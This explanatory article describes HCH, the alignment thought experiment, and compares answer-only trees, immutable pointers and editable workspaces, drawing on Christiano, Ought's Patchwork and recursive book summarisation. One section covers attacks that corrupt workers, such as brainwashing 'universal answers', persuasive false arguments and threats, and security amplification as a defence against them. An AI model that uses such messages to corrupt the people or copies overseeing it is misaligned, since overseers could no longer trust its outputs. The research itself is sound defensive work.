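# Answer-Only Calls, Pointers and Shared Workspaces in HCH Systems

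## What HCH is and the three ways its parts can share information

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies. The researcher Paul Christiano published the idea in January 2016. Nobody can build HCH in full, because it would take a perfect imitation of a person and an endless supply of copies. Researchers use it as a precise account of what a person would conclude after very long and careful thought, and as a target for training AI systems on questions too hard for one person to answer or check.

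Researchers have proposed three rules for what information the copies may pass to one another. Under the strictest rule, a copy receives only a question and returns only an answer. A looser rule also lets copies pass one another short labels that stand for long texts, provided the texts never change. The loosest rule gives them shared documents that stay open to editing, so later copies can correct what earlier ones wrote. The choice of rule affects which questions the system can answer, how much work it does to answer them, and how far a single mistake spreads.

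### How the recursion works

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018, a repost of the 2016 text) defines HCH through a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. The definition leaves open who Hugh is and how long each copy has to think, so Rafael Harth, a commenter on the post, described HCH as a family of schemes, one for each choice of a person *h* and a time limit *t*.

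Other commenters asked how the chain ever ends. If Hugh passes a hard question to the machine unchanged, the simulated Hugh does the same, and nobody does any work. One of them, Vaniver, proposed that Hugh answer whatever he can unaided and split anything harder into smaller questions. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask for a proof of each. The copy who receives the first lemma may split it again, until some copy gets a piece simple enough to prove outright. The copies then pass their proofs back up the chain.

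The remedy works only if each question is smaller than the one it came from. Christiano conceded that without this condition, the definition does not describe a unique system. The commenter cousin_it gave the example of a "universal answer" that brainwashes every copy who reads it into returning the same answer, which satisfies the definition at every level. Christiano replied that designers would have to work to rule out bad cases and should not expect a method to avoid them by luck.

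In the same discussion, cousin_it asked what a finite version could do if each person had one day to think and could ask ten questions, and the tree had ten levels. Such a tree holds about 1.1 billion people, who together think for about three million years. Christiano guessed that it could go from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could pass pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it doubted it, because one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. This doubt is serious because no copy learns calculus the way a student does. Whatever the tree learns has to be in the messages that copies send one another, and the sharing rules determine how much those messages can hold.

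### A model of judgment and a target for training

Christiano offered HCH primarily as a precise definition of the vague phrase "a human's enlightened judgment". HCH defines it as the answer Hugh would give if he could consult unlimited copies of himself. Christiano thought this was the best specification available at the time, though he acknowledged that it had many problems.

AI developers can also use HCH as a training target. For any prediction algorithm *P*, Christiano defined a practical counterpart, HCHᴾ, as *P*'s prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This is easier to implement than a direct prediction of HCH, because *P* only has to predict one human who has some help. By construction, HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than *P*. Christiano also noted that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

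Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training procedure with the name iterated amplification. It involves a human expert *H* and a model *X*, which at first answers at random. One round runs as follows:

1. *H* receives a question *Q* and writes a subquestion that would help with it.
2. A copy of *X* answers the subquestion. *H* reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
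3. *H* writes an answer *A* to the original question. This is the amplification step, and the paper writes Amplifyᴴ(*X*) for the team of *H* and the copies of *X*.
4. *X* trains to predict *A* from *Q* alone. This step is distillation: the model learns to give directly the answer that the whole team gave.

To save human labour, another model learns to imitate *H*'s part and generates the training examples. In the early rounds, *H* does all the useful work. Once *X* can answer simple questions, *H* and *X* together can answer slightly harder ones, and *X* then learns to answer those. If all goes well, *X* ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of *H* would do.

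Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one, *X* received a random rearrangement σ of up to 64 items and had to find where an item *x* ends up after *k* applications of σ. The rule for splitting the question was σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)), with one extra application of σ when the total number of applications was odd, so each question became two questions of half the size. *X* learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to *H* per task, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. However, *H* in these experiments was a hand-written program, so the results don't show whether people can split up real questions.

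*X* learns to give the tree's answers by whatever internal process works, and it keeps none of the tree when training ends. The sharing rules determine which answers *X* learns to copy, so they matter even if nobody ever runs the full tree.

### Workers, calls and budgets

Much of the working vocabulary comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes its research question, which it named factored cognition, as whether many small pieces of thinking, by people who do not know the big picture, can add up to answers to difficult questions. In the first half of 2018 Ought released two prototypes. Mosaic was a web app for building trees of questions and answers with pointers, and Patchwork was a command-line program meant as a sounder base for several users and for automation. At that stage Ought had run only informal experiments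 with a single user, and it did not yet know how much harder the work becomes when people are fully isolated from one another. LessWrong's *Ought* page lists a 2020 trial of a different design, in which people solved maths problems by relay.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from March 2018, starts with a worker *H* who has 15 minutes, and a procedure *f*(*x*, *n*) that takes a task *x* and may call on *H* at most *n* times. In the simplest case, *f*(*x*, *n*) = *H*(*x*), so one worker answers alone. A chain of workers does better, since each can read the notes of the one before. With recursion, every worker can call on other workers, up to a total of *n* calls. If *n* has no limit, the result is HCH.

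A worker is the person or model copy who handles one call and is then gone. A call is one request to one worker, and a subcall is a call that a worker makes. The context is everything a worker can see while handling a call.

Ought's example is the question "What is 351 * 5019?" The worker who receives it sees a workspace. This is a record with the question at the top, an empty body for notes and subquestions, and a blank space for the reply. She asks "What is 300 * 5019?" and the answer, 1505700, appears in the body. She asks "What is 50 * 5019?" and gets 250950. Finally she asks for the sum of 1505700, 250950 and 5019, receives 1761669 and sends that as her reply. Three other workers answered the subquestions in workspaces with the same layout. Each could have split their question further, and none of them saw the number 351.

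Even in this small case, waiting for answers would give the first worker more thinking time than the 15-minute limit is meant to allow. Ought preferred to stop the clock at each subcall and give the workspace to a new worker when the answer arrives. Four people then use the top workspace in turn, and the multiplication takes seven people in all. Any thoughts a worker did not write down are lost at each handover, so the workspace needs room for notes.

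Budgets limit the number of calls. Each workspace's budget is the number of further calls it may cause, and a worker who makes a subcall gives it part of that budget as a ceiling. Suppose the top workspace starts with 20 calls and allots 5 of them to the first multiplication. If that subcall uses 2, the top workspace has 18 left. Budgets matter to Ought because it wanted a guarantee that some finite amount of work is enough for any task and any achievable quality of answer, and an unlimited tree does not provide one.

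### One book, three designs

Multiplication is easy for the workers because every question fits on one line. Ought's list of target tasks opens with a harder one, which is to read a book and explain why a character did something. Suppose the book is a 300-page novel, the question is why the main character burns a letter near the end, and each worker can read three pages before time runs out. Covering the text takes at least 100 workers. The harder problem is that the reason may lie in passages far apart. A remark on page 12 may explain the fire on page 280 only when combined with a debt mentioned on page 150, and the worker who reads page 12 cannot know that the remark matters.

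In an **answer-only tree**, or weak HCH, a subcall takes a question and returns an answer, and workers pass nothing else to each other. The novel is too long to fit into a question, so something outside the tree has to cut it into 100 pieces and paste one into each of 100 questions, such as "Do these three pages give the character a reason to destroy a letter?" The workers above see only the short replies and have to build the explanation from them.

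The **immutable-pointer design** adds pointers, short labels such as #1 that stand for data a worker has not opened. What a pointer refers to never changes. The first worker receives the question with a pointer to the whole novel and can pass both on without reading a page. A subcall can open a few pages and answer with a pointer to a passage or to an earlier worker who can take follow-up questions.

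In the **editable-workspace design**, every workspace stays open to edits after it replies. When the debt on page 150 is discovered, a worker higher up can rewrite the question about page 12 to mention it. The system then marks the page-12 workspace as stale, meaning it needs another look. If the next worker there changes the reply, the mark moves to the workspace that relied on the old reply.

### Two meanings of "strong HCH"

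Christiano calls the version with pointers strong HCH, but the term has picked up a second meaning. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's work, describes strong HCH as a version in which workers communicate directly and "read and write to some shared external memory". Zhu uses this memory to explain how people who know no calculus might still design a rocket. The knowledge builds up in the memory, while the individual workers resemble ants in a colony. Read literally, this is an editable workspace, since any worker can overwrite the memory. The description carries some authority because Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his agenda, with the caveat that small points might have been worded differently.

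In Christiano's own version, however, messages and worker states are immutable, so a worker cannot alter a message, only compose a new one. Ought applies the same rule to conversations between workers. In its example, a worker asks @1, a pointer to another worker, for the size of a football field. The reply is 4351 square metres, and it comes with a new pointer, @2, to the same worker after the exchange. A follow-up about soccer goes to @2 and returns 7140 square metres and a pointer @3. @1 still points to the worker before it heard any question, so anyone who holds @1 can start a new conversation from there.

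Zhu's wording may only loosely describe this. Workers who keep producing new texts and passing on pointers to them can imitate a memory that grows over time. The two versions differ when a text turns out to be wrong. In a shared memory, one correction reaches everyone who looks there afterwards, whereas in the immutable version anyone with the old pointer still sees the old text.

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) distinguishes weak from strong HCH in much the same way. Questions and answers are plain finite strings in weak HCH, while in strong HCH they may include pointers to texts that can themselves contain pointers. According to the updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, that one change extends the problems the system has been proven to solve, given idealised workers and models, from those solvable in exponential time to all those a computer can decide.

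Strong HCH here means the immutable version, with pointers both to texts and to earlier workers. HCH alone covers all three designs. Older posts use the terms less consistently. Zhu remarked that most people used "HCH" to mean the weak form, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one.

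## The case for calls that only return answers

Workers in an answer-only tree can share less than workers in the other two designs. The main argument for this restriction is that it makes it easy for designers to tell each worker exactly what to do, check any call by itself, and train a model on the results without extra machinery. The restriction may also improve safety, because a worker who reads very little is hard to mislead.

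### The worker's duty

Ought describes a worker's duty to whoever made the call: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." A worker can follow this rule without knowing anything about the rest of the tree, because its answer is the only thing it can affect.

If the worker could also delete a line from notes that others read, the deletion might help the caller but harm someone in a distant branch who relied on that line. The one-line duty doesn't cover how to weigh the two. Designers would need more rules about who may change what, and every worker would have to understand them. Ought used this argument to defend pointers to data that never changes, so it supports immutable pointers as much as the answer-only tree.

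A worker can do more for its caller than solve the problem. In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, Vaniver suggested that a copy who gets stuck could tell its caller. A careful worker also says how far to rely on its answer. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model are in some ways easier to coordinate than human staff, because each copy is trained only to solve the problem in front of it, and nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting incentives. But a worker learns the caller's purpose only from the question, so even a conscientious worker can give a useless answer if the question is badly worded.

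### Calls as pure functions

A call in an answer-only tree is close to a pure function of the question. A pure function is a procedure whose output depends only on its input and that has no other effects. Multiplying two numbers is a pure function, but looking up today's weather is not, because the same request can give a different result tomorrow.

This makes a call easy to check. Anyone who doubts an answer can put the same question to a fresh copy, without reconstructing what was happening elsewhere in the tree. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues relied on this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), when they trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each passage, then groups of summaries, until one summary remained. People supervised the training by writing or comparing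 summaries for single steps. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one step. Because the task was split up, they could train the model on books they had never read. They could also trace an isolated fact in the final summary back down the tree to its passage.

Calls that don't depend on each other can run in any order, or all at once. If each call takes 15 minutes, 111 calls take almost 28 hours one after another, but a three-level tree of 111 calls takes 45 minutes with enough workers. Wu and colleagues gave up part of this advantage to help the model follow the plot. Their program gave the model summaries of earlier passages along with each new passage, so it had to process the passages in order. Each call still depended only on its input, but answers passed between calls on the same level as well as up the tree.

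Real workers are not perfectly pure functions, since two people may answer the same question differently, and a language model that picks its words partly at random may answer it differently each time. In an answer-only tree, though, these differences come from the worker, and other branches cannot cause them.

### What distillation needs

Distillation, which trains a model on the team's questions and answers, works best if each question has one right target. With a shared notebook, the same question can have more than one.

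Suppose workers keep a notebook of facts about local roads, and three times in one morning someone asks, "Can a 20-tonne lorry cross the Mill Road bridge?" Between these questions, other workers update the bridge's entry.

| Time | Notebook entry | Answer that becomes the training target |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Limit 25 tonnes | Yes |
| 10:05 | Corrected: limit 18 tonnes | No |
| 10:10 | Repairs finished: limit 22 tonnes | Yes |

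Every answer was right when the worker gave it. But the model's input is only the question, which is the same each time, so the best it can learn from these three examples is to say yes with a probability of two thirds. More training on the same data would not help, because the input leaves out the weight limit. In an answer-only tree, the limit has to appear in the question or come back from a subcall. "The limit is 18 tonnes. Can a 20-tonne lorry cross?" and the same question with a limit of 22 tonnes are different inputs, so the model can learn to answer no to the first and yes to the second.

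Designers could instead add the notebook to the model's input. That restores a fixed mapping, but the model then has to read the notebook every time, and its users have to maintain one. The training data also leaves out edits to the notebook. If a worker mainly corrected the notebook and replied to the caller with just "Done", the model learns to reply "Done" but doesn't learn to make the correction.

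Christiano and colleagues made their model treat questions independently by leaving out the component that would have let questions in the same batch influence one another. The model also processed each body of facts once and then answered many questions about it, which sped up training about tenfold.

Their targets still changed, because the team's answers improve as the model does. To steady training, they generated targets with an average of recent versions of the model and discarded each question-answer pair after about ten uses. This drift causes less trouble than the drift in the notebook example, because it follows the model's progress and everyone who asks a question at a given time is consulting the same system.

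### Small inputs and small attacks

An attack, in Christiano's sense, is a series of messages that makes a worker stop cooperating, such as a persuasive but false argument or a threat. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* proposes a defence that assigns every question a measure of complexity. Workers keep splitting hard questions until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack that would work on an individual, so no worker reads enough to be corrupted.

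*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) explains how strict this condition is. It contrasts a "high bandwidth" worker, who reads as much as time allows, with a "low bandwidth" one, who is only allowed to see inputs from a limited set. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. In ordinary English, these sizes correspond to messages of roughly 10 and 38 words. At one minute per input, checking how a worker responds to all 10⁸ would take about 190 years of round-the-clock work, which a large team could share, but no team could check 10³⁰.

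The drawback is that workers can't use knowledge that depends on seeing the whole task. Someone who sees a sentence two words at a time cannot translate it as well as someone who reads all of it. Saunders concluded that such a system would reason quite unlike a person, and became more nervous about whether the approach would work.

The safety argument for the answer-only tree is weaker than it first appears. The low-bandwidth scheme has workers pass on material they have not read, which a tree without pointers cannot do. The answer-only tree still gives a weaker protection, because a manipulative passage on page 40 of a book reaches only the worker who reads that page and can influence the rest of the tree only through that worker's short reply. A short attack could still get through.

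### The novel in 111 calls

The 300-page novel illustrates the drawbacks that come with these advantages. The question is still why the main character burns a letter on page 280. If a page holds 300 words, a worker's three-page limit is 900 words.

The outside program makes 100 calls, one for every three pages, and each worker says in at most 90 words whether those pages give the character a reason to destroy a letter. Ten more workers each read ten replies, up to 900 words, and merge them into 90. One last worker reads the ten merged replies, about 900 words from a 90,000-word book, and writes the answer. That makes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 calls.

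Suppose that on page 12, at a family dinner, the character's brother amuses everyone by copying their father's signature. On page 150 a moneylender says the father signed for a large loan. The letter she burns on page 280 is the lender's, and it bears the father's signature. Her brother forged the signature, and she burns the letter to protect him.

The worker with pages 10 to 12 replies, "No. A family dinner, and nobody mentions a letter." This is a reasonable reply to the question, so the worker who merges the replies for pages 1 to 30 leaves out the dinner and reports nothing of interest. Two other merging workers report the loan and the fire, and the last worker concludes that the character wanted to hide her father's debt. The answer is plausible but wrong, and someone who checked each call against its own input would find no clear mistake.

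The last worker might wonder whether the signature was genuine but cannot follow this up under this design. The call that covered page 12 has ended. A new worker could answer only if given the page, which the last worker has never seen and so cannot paste in.

Wu and colleagues ran into the same problem. They warned that their method may miss early details that matter only later, as in mystery novels. It may also miss a slow build-up of love or resentment if each sign is too minor for a chapter summary. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. Their model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. More than 5% of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that some human-written summaries received. On average, though,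 its summaries were significantly worse than human ones, and whole-book summaries scored lower than any of the single steps. These GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, far less than later models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But more skill would not fix the missing clue, since even an excellent reader who sees only pages 10 to 12 has no reason to mention the signature.

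### Repairs within the design

The simplest fix is to ask a better question. "List anything about money, signatures or letters, even if it seems trivial" would catch the dinner scene. Wu and colleagues tried something similar on 100 questions from NarrativeQA, a test of questions about books and film scripts. When they added the question to every step of the tree, they judged 29 of the 100 clearly answerable from the resulting summaries, compared with 10 from general summaries. The sample was small and the researchers did the grading themselves, but the gap is large.

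The drawback is that the whole tree has to run again for each question. Answering 30 questions about the novel from a general summary takes 141 calls, 111 for the summary and one for each question. Running a separate tree with each question built in takes 3,330. Someone also has to guess that signatures matter. The last worker might guess this after a first run, but a second run would need all 111 calls again, because the wording of every question has changed and the old answers can't be reused.

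Another fix is to let the pieces overlap. If each three-page piece shares a page with the next, the program needs 150 pieces, and the tree grows to 168 calls, including the extra merging. This preserves clues that straddle a cut. Wu and colleagues found that moving the cuts changed the summaries significantly, even when the model made no random choices. But overlap cannot put distant pages, such as 12 and 150, in the same piece.

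With a larger budget, the answer-only tree can find this explanation. Since a worker can read three pages, the program could give every possible set of three pages to some worker. A 300-page book has 4,455,100 such sets, and merging the replies would bring the total to nearly five million calls, about 45,000 times the original number. One of those workers would see pages 12, 150 and 280 together and could work out the forgery. If the explanation depended on small hints spread over 40 pages, no single worker could see them all, and a bigger budget would help only if the replies preserved the hints.

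### Three general objections

Some inputs are too large to pass to the first worker, as in Ought's example of sorting a list of a million items. An outside program can cut up the list, as it did the novel, but no worker can return the sorted list, which is also a million items long. The tree can still produce it by finding each item's rank separately. If a worker can read 1,000 items, counting the items smaller than a given one takes 1,000 calls, plus some to add up the counts. Ranking all the items would take over a billion calls, and an outside program would have to assemble the result.

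Christiano and colleagues used a more generous setup. Their expert never saw the whole context, which in real use might be a hundred-page design document, but could ask for single facts from it and immediately receive correct answers. This removes the need to cut the input in advance, because workers can choose what to look up. It also works somewhat like pointers, since every worker has access to a fixed text that nobody put in the question.

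Another objection is that the tree repeats work. Vaniver noted that different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Reusing stored answers helps when two workers ask exactly the same question, but not when the wording differs slightly. Christiano and colleagues reply, more convincingly, that the tree need not be efficient if its only job is to produce training examples. Ten copies that together do 10% better than one copy still give the model something to learn from. Their training never ran a full tree, only a single round of splitting per example, which took 3 to 10 calls to the model. Once the model has learned a lemma, it can supply that lemma to any branch that needs it. None of their five splitting methods would have been efficient as an ordinary recursive program, yet the model learned all five tasks. This reply depends on the model being able to learn what the lower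 levels of the tree would have worked out.

The hardest objection to answer-only calls is that some understanding does not fit in an answer. But *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) gives an example in which short answers are enough. To find out whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, a person asks a weak assistant how to measure solubility, then how much of each dissolves in a litre. The assistant answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so sugar is about six times as soluble. The person can use each answer without knowing anything else about chemistry.

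In Christiano's contrasting example, people who have never encountered calculus write a good textbook on general relativity, each working for one day. If none of them can grasp the theory in a day, the understanding has to be spread over many workers, who must still write individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano called this a hard problem and did not offer a solution.

One reply is that workers can pass on understanding in instalments. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu describes a worker who makes partial progress and gives it to another worker to continue. An answer-only tree can do this if the notes fit in the next question, which suits a proof better than a theory that takes hundreds of pages to explain. Christiano has also suggested that judgments that seem to depend on everything at once can sometimes be broken down into small claims. He tried an informal game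 in which two debaters argued about what an image showed. One might say that it was a cat because it had pointy ears, then that two lines met at a certain angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge could look at. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily. This is encouraging, but he played only three times, and ears and edges are easier to name than the ideas in a physics textbook.

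*Capability amplification* also describes a limit that splitting up a task cannot overcome. Suppose a person's brain holds a random function that gives a yes or no for any string of bits, and the only way to learn its value is to read the person the whole string. If no worker has time to hear more than *N* bits, a tree with any number of workers can never find the value for a string of *N* + 1 bits. Christiano thought this mattered only if the function held something useful, such as a skill at making predictions that works only on the full evidence. The same limit applies to designs with pointers or workspaces if each worker has the same short time.

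Many of the tree's failures are less fundamental than this and happen because the source text is lost on the way up. Wu and colleagues considered letting the people judging a summary go back to the original passages whenever the lower-level summaries were confusing or contradicted each other. They found the idea appealing but did not build it, partly because their models could read so little text at once.

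## The case for pointers to data that never changes

In the novel example, the last worker couldn't find out whether the signature was genuine because she had no way to go back to page 12. With a pointer to the whole book, she could have opened the page herself. Because the book never changes, a call's answer still depends only on what the worker receives, as in the answer-only tree.

Pointers also let workers return long answers. In the transcript of a talk, Ought (2018) gives the task "Write an inspiring essay about architecture". Nobody can delegate this task in plain text because the essay is too long to fit in an answer. With pointers, the worker can return a label that refers to the essay.

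### Meta-execution

Christiano calls his most detailed version of the design meta-execution. It starts with a competent worker, A, who has acceptable values, and aims to combine many copies of A into a more capable system with the same values. The copies carry out the system's decision process step by step, repeatedly answering what should happen next, rather than being asked to make the decisions directly.

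Workers exchange messages made up of text and pointers to other messages or workers. Christiano writes the pointers as colours in brackets. "The list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]" is a complete message, even for a worker who has opened neither pointer. A tree of messages can therefore represent an object of any size while each worker sees only a few messages at a time.

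The process begins when a copy of A receives a message asking what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue]. The pointer [red] stands for everything the system has kept from earlier, and [blue] for whatever has just arrived. The worker can then do four things:

1. **Look.** She follows a pointer and reads the message behind it.
2. **Spawn.** She creates a new worker and receives a pointer to it.
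3. **Ask.** She sends a message to a worker and sees the reply.
4. **Reply.** She writes an answer, which goes to whoever started her and ends her work.

Her messages can include pointers she has never opened. To find the smallest item in a list, she can ask another worker for the smallest item in [purple] according to [blue], where [purple] points to the list and [blue] points to a third worker who can compare two items. She doesn't need to know what is in the list or how the third worker compares items.

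The first worker's reply determines what the whole system does, but it may consist largely of pointers, and the system's output must be plain text. A program therefore asks what string the system should output, then asks for the string's first character and for the rest of the string. To identify a character, it asks for the character's numeric code, and to identify that number, it asks whether it is zero and whether it is even. Every chain of questions ends in a yes or a no, and the program asks again if it gets any other reply. It also asks what state the system should end up in. The answer is already a message, so the program stores it unopened as the next [red].

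Workers pass on budgets much as in Ought's scheme, but Christiano counts operations instead of calls. The first worker might start with 10⁹ operations, and each look or message uses one. A worker who runs out must reply immediately, but the reply can explain the problem and ask for more.

### Why asking A leaves A unchanged

Follow-up questions work as in Ought's football example. Someone who sends A a question *q* gets back the answer *a* and a pointer to a new worker, A′, which remembers both, while the original A has no memory of *q*. This is possible because Christiano assumes that A runs on a computer, so a program can save a copy of it at any moment.

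This is useful when earlier information could bias a judgment. Suppose a worker has asked A to assess an essay and now wants an opinion on a rebuttal. She can send the rebuttal to A′ for a comparison with the essay, or to A for an opinion that the essay has not influenced. Messages can also contain pointers to workers. In an example from Ought, a caller asks one worker to let two others debate a question and to return a list of their arguments.

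Messages follow the same rule. A worker who asks for [purple] in sorted order receives a pointer to a new list, [black], and [purple] stays unsorted. The new object can share parts with the old one, so a worker can revise data without copying all of it. To correct page 12 of a 300-page book stored as a chain of pages, a worker writes a new page 12, builds new links for the first 12 pages, and reuses the other 288 pages unchanged.

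### The argument against editing

Christiano's scheme, which bans changes to data, closely resembles Lisp, a programming language built around functions. Many other ways of organising a computation can run the same programs, including ones in which workers overwrite shared memory. Christiano objects to these because of what each worker would have to know.

Any program that changes its own data relies on conventions about that data. For example, a list may have to stay sorted, or only one procedure may be allowed to clear a certain table. These conventions differ from program to program, and a programmer who doesn't know them will break something. In meta-execution, copies of A assemble the program as they go, so A would need to start with a rule for changing shared objects that suits every program the copies might assemble. Christiano saw no simple rule of this kind.

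Ought's one-line duty to the caller has the same problem because it doesn't cover deletions from notes that distant workers use. In the novel example, a worker who wanted to drop page 150 from a shared list of relevant pages would have to find out who else relied on it. If the list cannot change, she returns a shorter list to her caller, who can check or ignore it, and everyone else still has the original. She needs only an ordinary sense of what makes an answer accurate and helpful.

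The argument shows that editing requires an extra agreement between workers, but it leaves open whether a workable one exists. People edit shared documents every day under rough conventions, and workers could write a workspace's purpose at the top. Christiano claimed only that he knew of no alternative as simple, and he invited readers to propose one.

### How Patchwork works

Ought's *Patchwork*, the command-line prototype from 2018, implements these ideas. The user types a question and then works through a series of contexts. Each context shows the question, a scratchpad for notes, any subquestions so far, and a pointer to the previous version of the workspace if there is one.

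Pointers in Patchwork are either locked or unlocked. A locked pointer appears only as a label, such as $12. An unlocked one appears in square brackets with its contents. The user can read her subquestions straight away, but their answers start out locked, with labels such as $a1 for the first answer. She can give four commands:

- `ask` poses a subquestion.
- `scratch` replaces the notes on the scratchpad.
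- `unlock` reveals what is behind a pointer.
- `reply` answers the question.

For each command, the program creates a successor context, which it may show to somebody else, and leaves the context on the screen unchanged. In Ought's description, the human maps a context to an action, and the program maps the context and action to a set of new contexts. An `ask` produces two, one for the caller, with the new subquestion added, and one for whoever will answer it. Even `scratch`, which looks like an edit, leaves the old notes in the previous workspace, where a later worker can find them.

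Patchwork stores identical data only once. If a user enters text that is already in the store, the program returns the address of the existing copy. If an answer that someone is still waiting for turns out to match stored data, the program records it as another name for that data. This is safe because nobody can edit stored data. If they could, a worker who corrected her own text would unknowingly change the text of everyone else who had written the same words.

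The program also evaluates lazily, so users can pass on answers that don't exist yet. A worker can ask one question, put the locked answer into a second question, and put the second answer into a third, without waiting. Her successor context has to wait only when she unlocks the third answer. The drawback is that someone may build on an answer that later turns out to be a failure. Ought's example is the question "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" Ought suggested preparing two successor contexts, one for success and one for failure, running the likelier one, and going back if the guess was wrong. Processors use the same method when they predict which branch of a program will run next.

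In Patchwork, a caller gets both an answer and a locked pointer to the workspace that produced it, such as $w1 for the first subquestion. Each workspace links to its own subquestions and to its predecessor, so the pointer gives access to a whole tree of past work. A worker who distrusts an answer can ask somebody to check the work behind it. However, Patchwork doesn't preserve which pointers a worker unlocked, so a checker cannot always tell what she had read when she answered. Ought described Patchwork as unfinished, with bugs and with building blocks that were probably not powerful enough for a complete HCH system.

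Access to past work can also replace a clarifying question. In an example from Ought, a worker is unsure which unit to use in her answer. If she has a pointer to the calls above hers, she can ask a subcall which unit would be most useful in the context of those calls, and the subcall returns "square metres". She learns what her caller needs without interrupting or changing the caller's work.

### The novel, page by page

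Ought's taxonomy describes a book stored as a linked list, in which each entry holds some text and a pointer to the rest. Someone who opens the pointers one after another soon has more text in front of her than she can read in time. She can avoid this by dealing with one entry herself and passing the rest of the list to a subcall.

In Patchwork, a user can store the 300-page novel as nested brackets, so that unlocking the book reveals two locked pointers, one to the first page and one to the rest of the book. The first worker receives the question "Why does the main character burn a letter near the end of $1?", where $1 is the locked novel. She asks the subquestion "Pick out the pages of $1 for which the answer to $2 is yes", where $2 is a pointer to the question "Does anyone write, receive or destroy a letter?" The wording of the subquestion works for any book and any search. The workers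 who handle it need to make only seven kinds of decision.

| What the worker sees | What she does |
|---|---|
| The subquestion, with both pointers locked | Unlocks $1 |
| $1 is empty | Replies "empty" |
| $1 holds a page, $3, and the rest of the book, $4 | Asks "What is the answer to $2 for page $3, yes or no?" |
| The same, with that question asked | Asks "Pick out the pages of $4 for which the answer to $2 is yes." |
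| The same, with both questions asked | Unlocks the first answer, $a1 |
| $a1 is "yes" | Replies with $3, followed by $a2 |
| $a1 is "no" | Replies with $a2 |

None of these workers reads a page or knows what the search is about. Other workers read the pages, each unlocking the search question, then one page, and answering yes or no.

The first worker gets back a list of pointers to pages. She asks for the last one and unlocks page 280, where the character burns a letter from the moneylender with her father's signature on it. She writes "Is the signature genuine?" on the scratchpad and runs the search again, with $2 now pointing to a new question: "Does anyone sign something or imitate a signature?" The new list includes pages 12 and 150. She unlocks both, which brings her to her three-page limit. With the dinner scene, the loan and the fire in one context, she can see that the brother forged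 the signature.

With pointers, a worker can ask a question after seeing the evidence that prompts it, so nobody had to guess before the run that signatures would matter.

### Caching with unopened pointers

Without caching, each page in the search takes five decisions from the table and three more from the worker who reads it. That makes 2,400 decisions for the book, plus two at the empty end of the list. Caching removes most of them. Before showing anyone a context, the program checks whether an earlier worker has already seen the same one, and if so, it repeats that worker's action.

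Unopened pointers make such matches far more common. Ought points out that a worker who acts without opening a pointer cannot have relied on its contents, so the program can reuse her action whatever is behind the pointer. Ought's example is finding the length of a list. If the list is empty, the answer is 0. If not, the worker asks for the remainder of the list, asks how long that is, and adds 1. Once people have handled both cases, the program can carry out the steps for any other list by itself.

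In the novel search, a person has to make each of the seven decisions in the table only once. The same is true of the page readers' decision to unlock the search question. A person has to make the decision to unlock the page once for each new search question, and has to give all 300 yes-or-no answers because every page has different text. The first search therefore takes 7 + 1 + 1 + 300 = 309 human decisions instead of 2,402, and the second takes 1 + 300 = 301.

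These savings depend on putting the search question behind a pointer. If the first worker had written "Pick out the pages of $1 that mention a letter", the search for signatures would have been worded differently, and people would have had to make all seven decisions again. Choosing what to hide therefore takes skill, and Ought suggested that software might eventually learn to do it.

Displaying the remaining budget in each context interferes with caching, because the number falls with every page and contexts that are otherwise identical no longer match. Ought proposed rounding the displayed budget to the nearest power of ten, hiding it behind a pointer, or replacing exact matching with a prediction of what the worker would do. Patchwork has no budgets, so cached actions could trigger one another forever until its developers added a check for loops.

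Caching also treats workers as pure functions, so it reuses one person's action for everyone, and a mistake in any of the seven decisions would repeat on every page. Ought noted that automating even 90% of actions wouldn't make a task practical if the number of actions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In that case a model has to learn to replace whole branches of the tree, which is what distillation is for. A model that imitates workers in contexts similar but not identical to earlier ones also needs a way to decide when to abstain, because even a small rate of wrong guesses can lead to a long series of inappropriate actions.

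### Two questions that automated an evaluator

Ought later built a successor to Patchwork called Affable, in which an engineer, Derek Elkins, tested how far caching could go. Elkins answered the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. For example, the expression λx.x is the function that returns whatever it receives. Elkins found the answers by acting out the steps of the CEK machine, a known evaluation procedure that keeps track of the expression it is working on, the current values of the variables, and what remains to be done.

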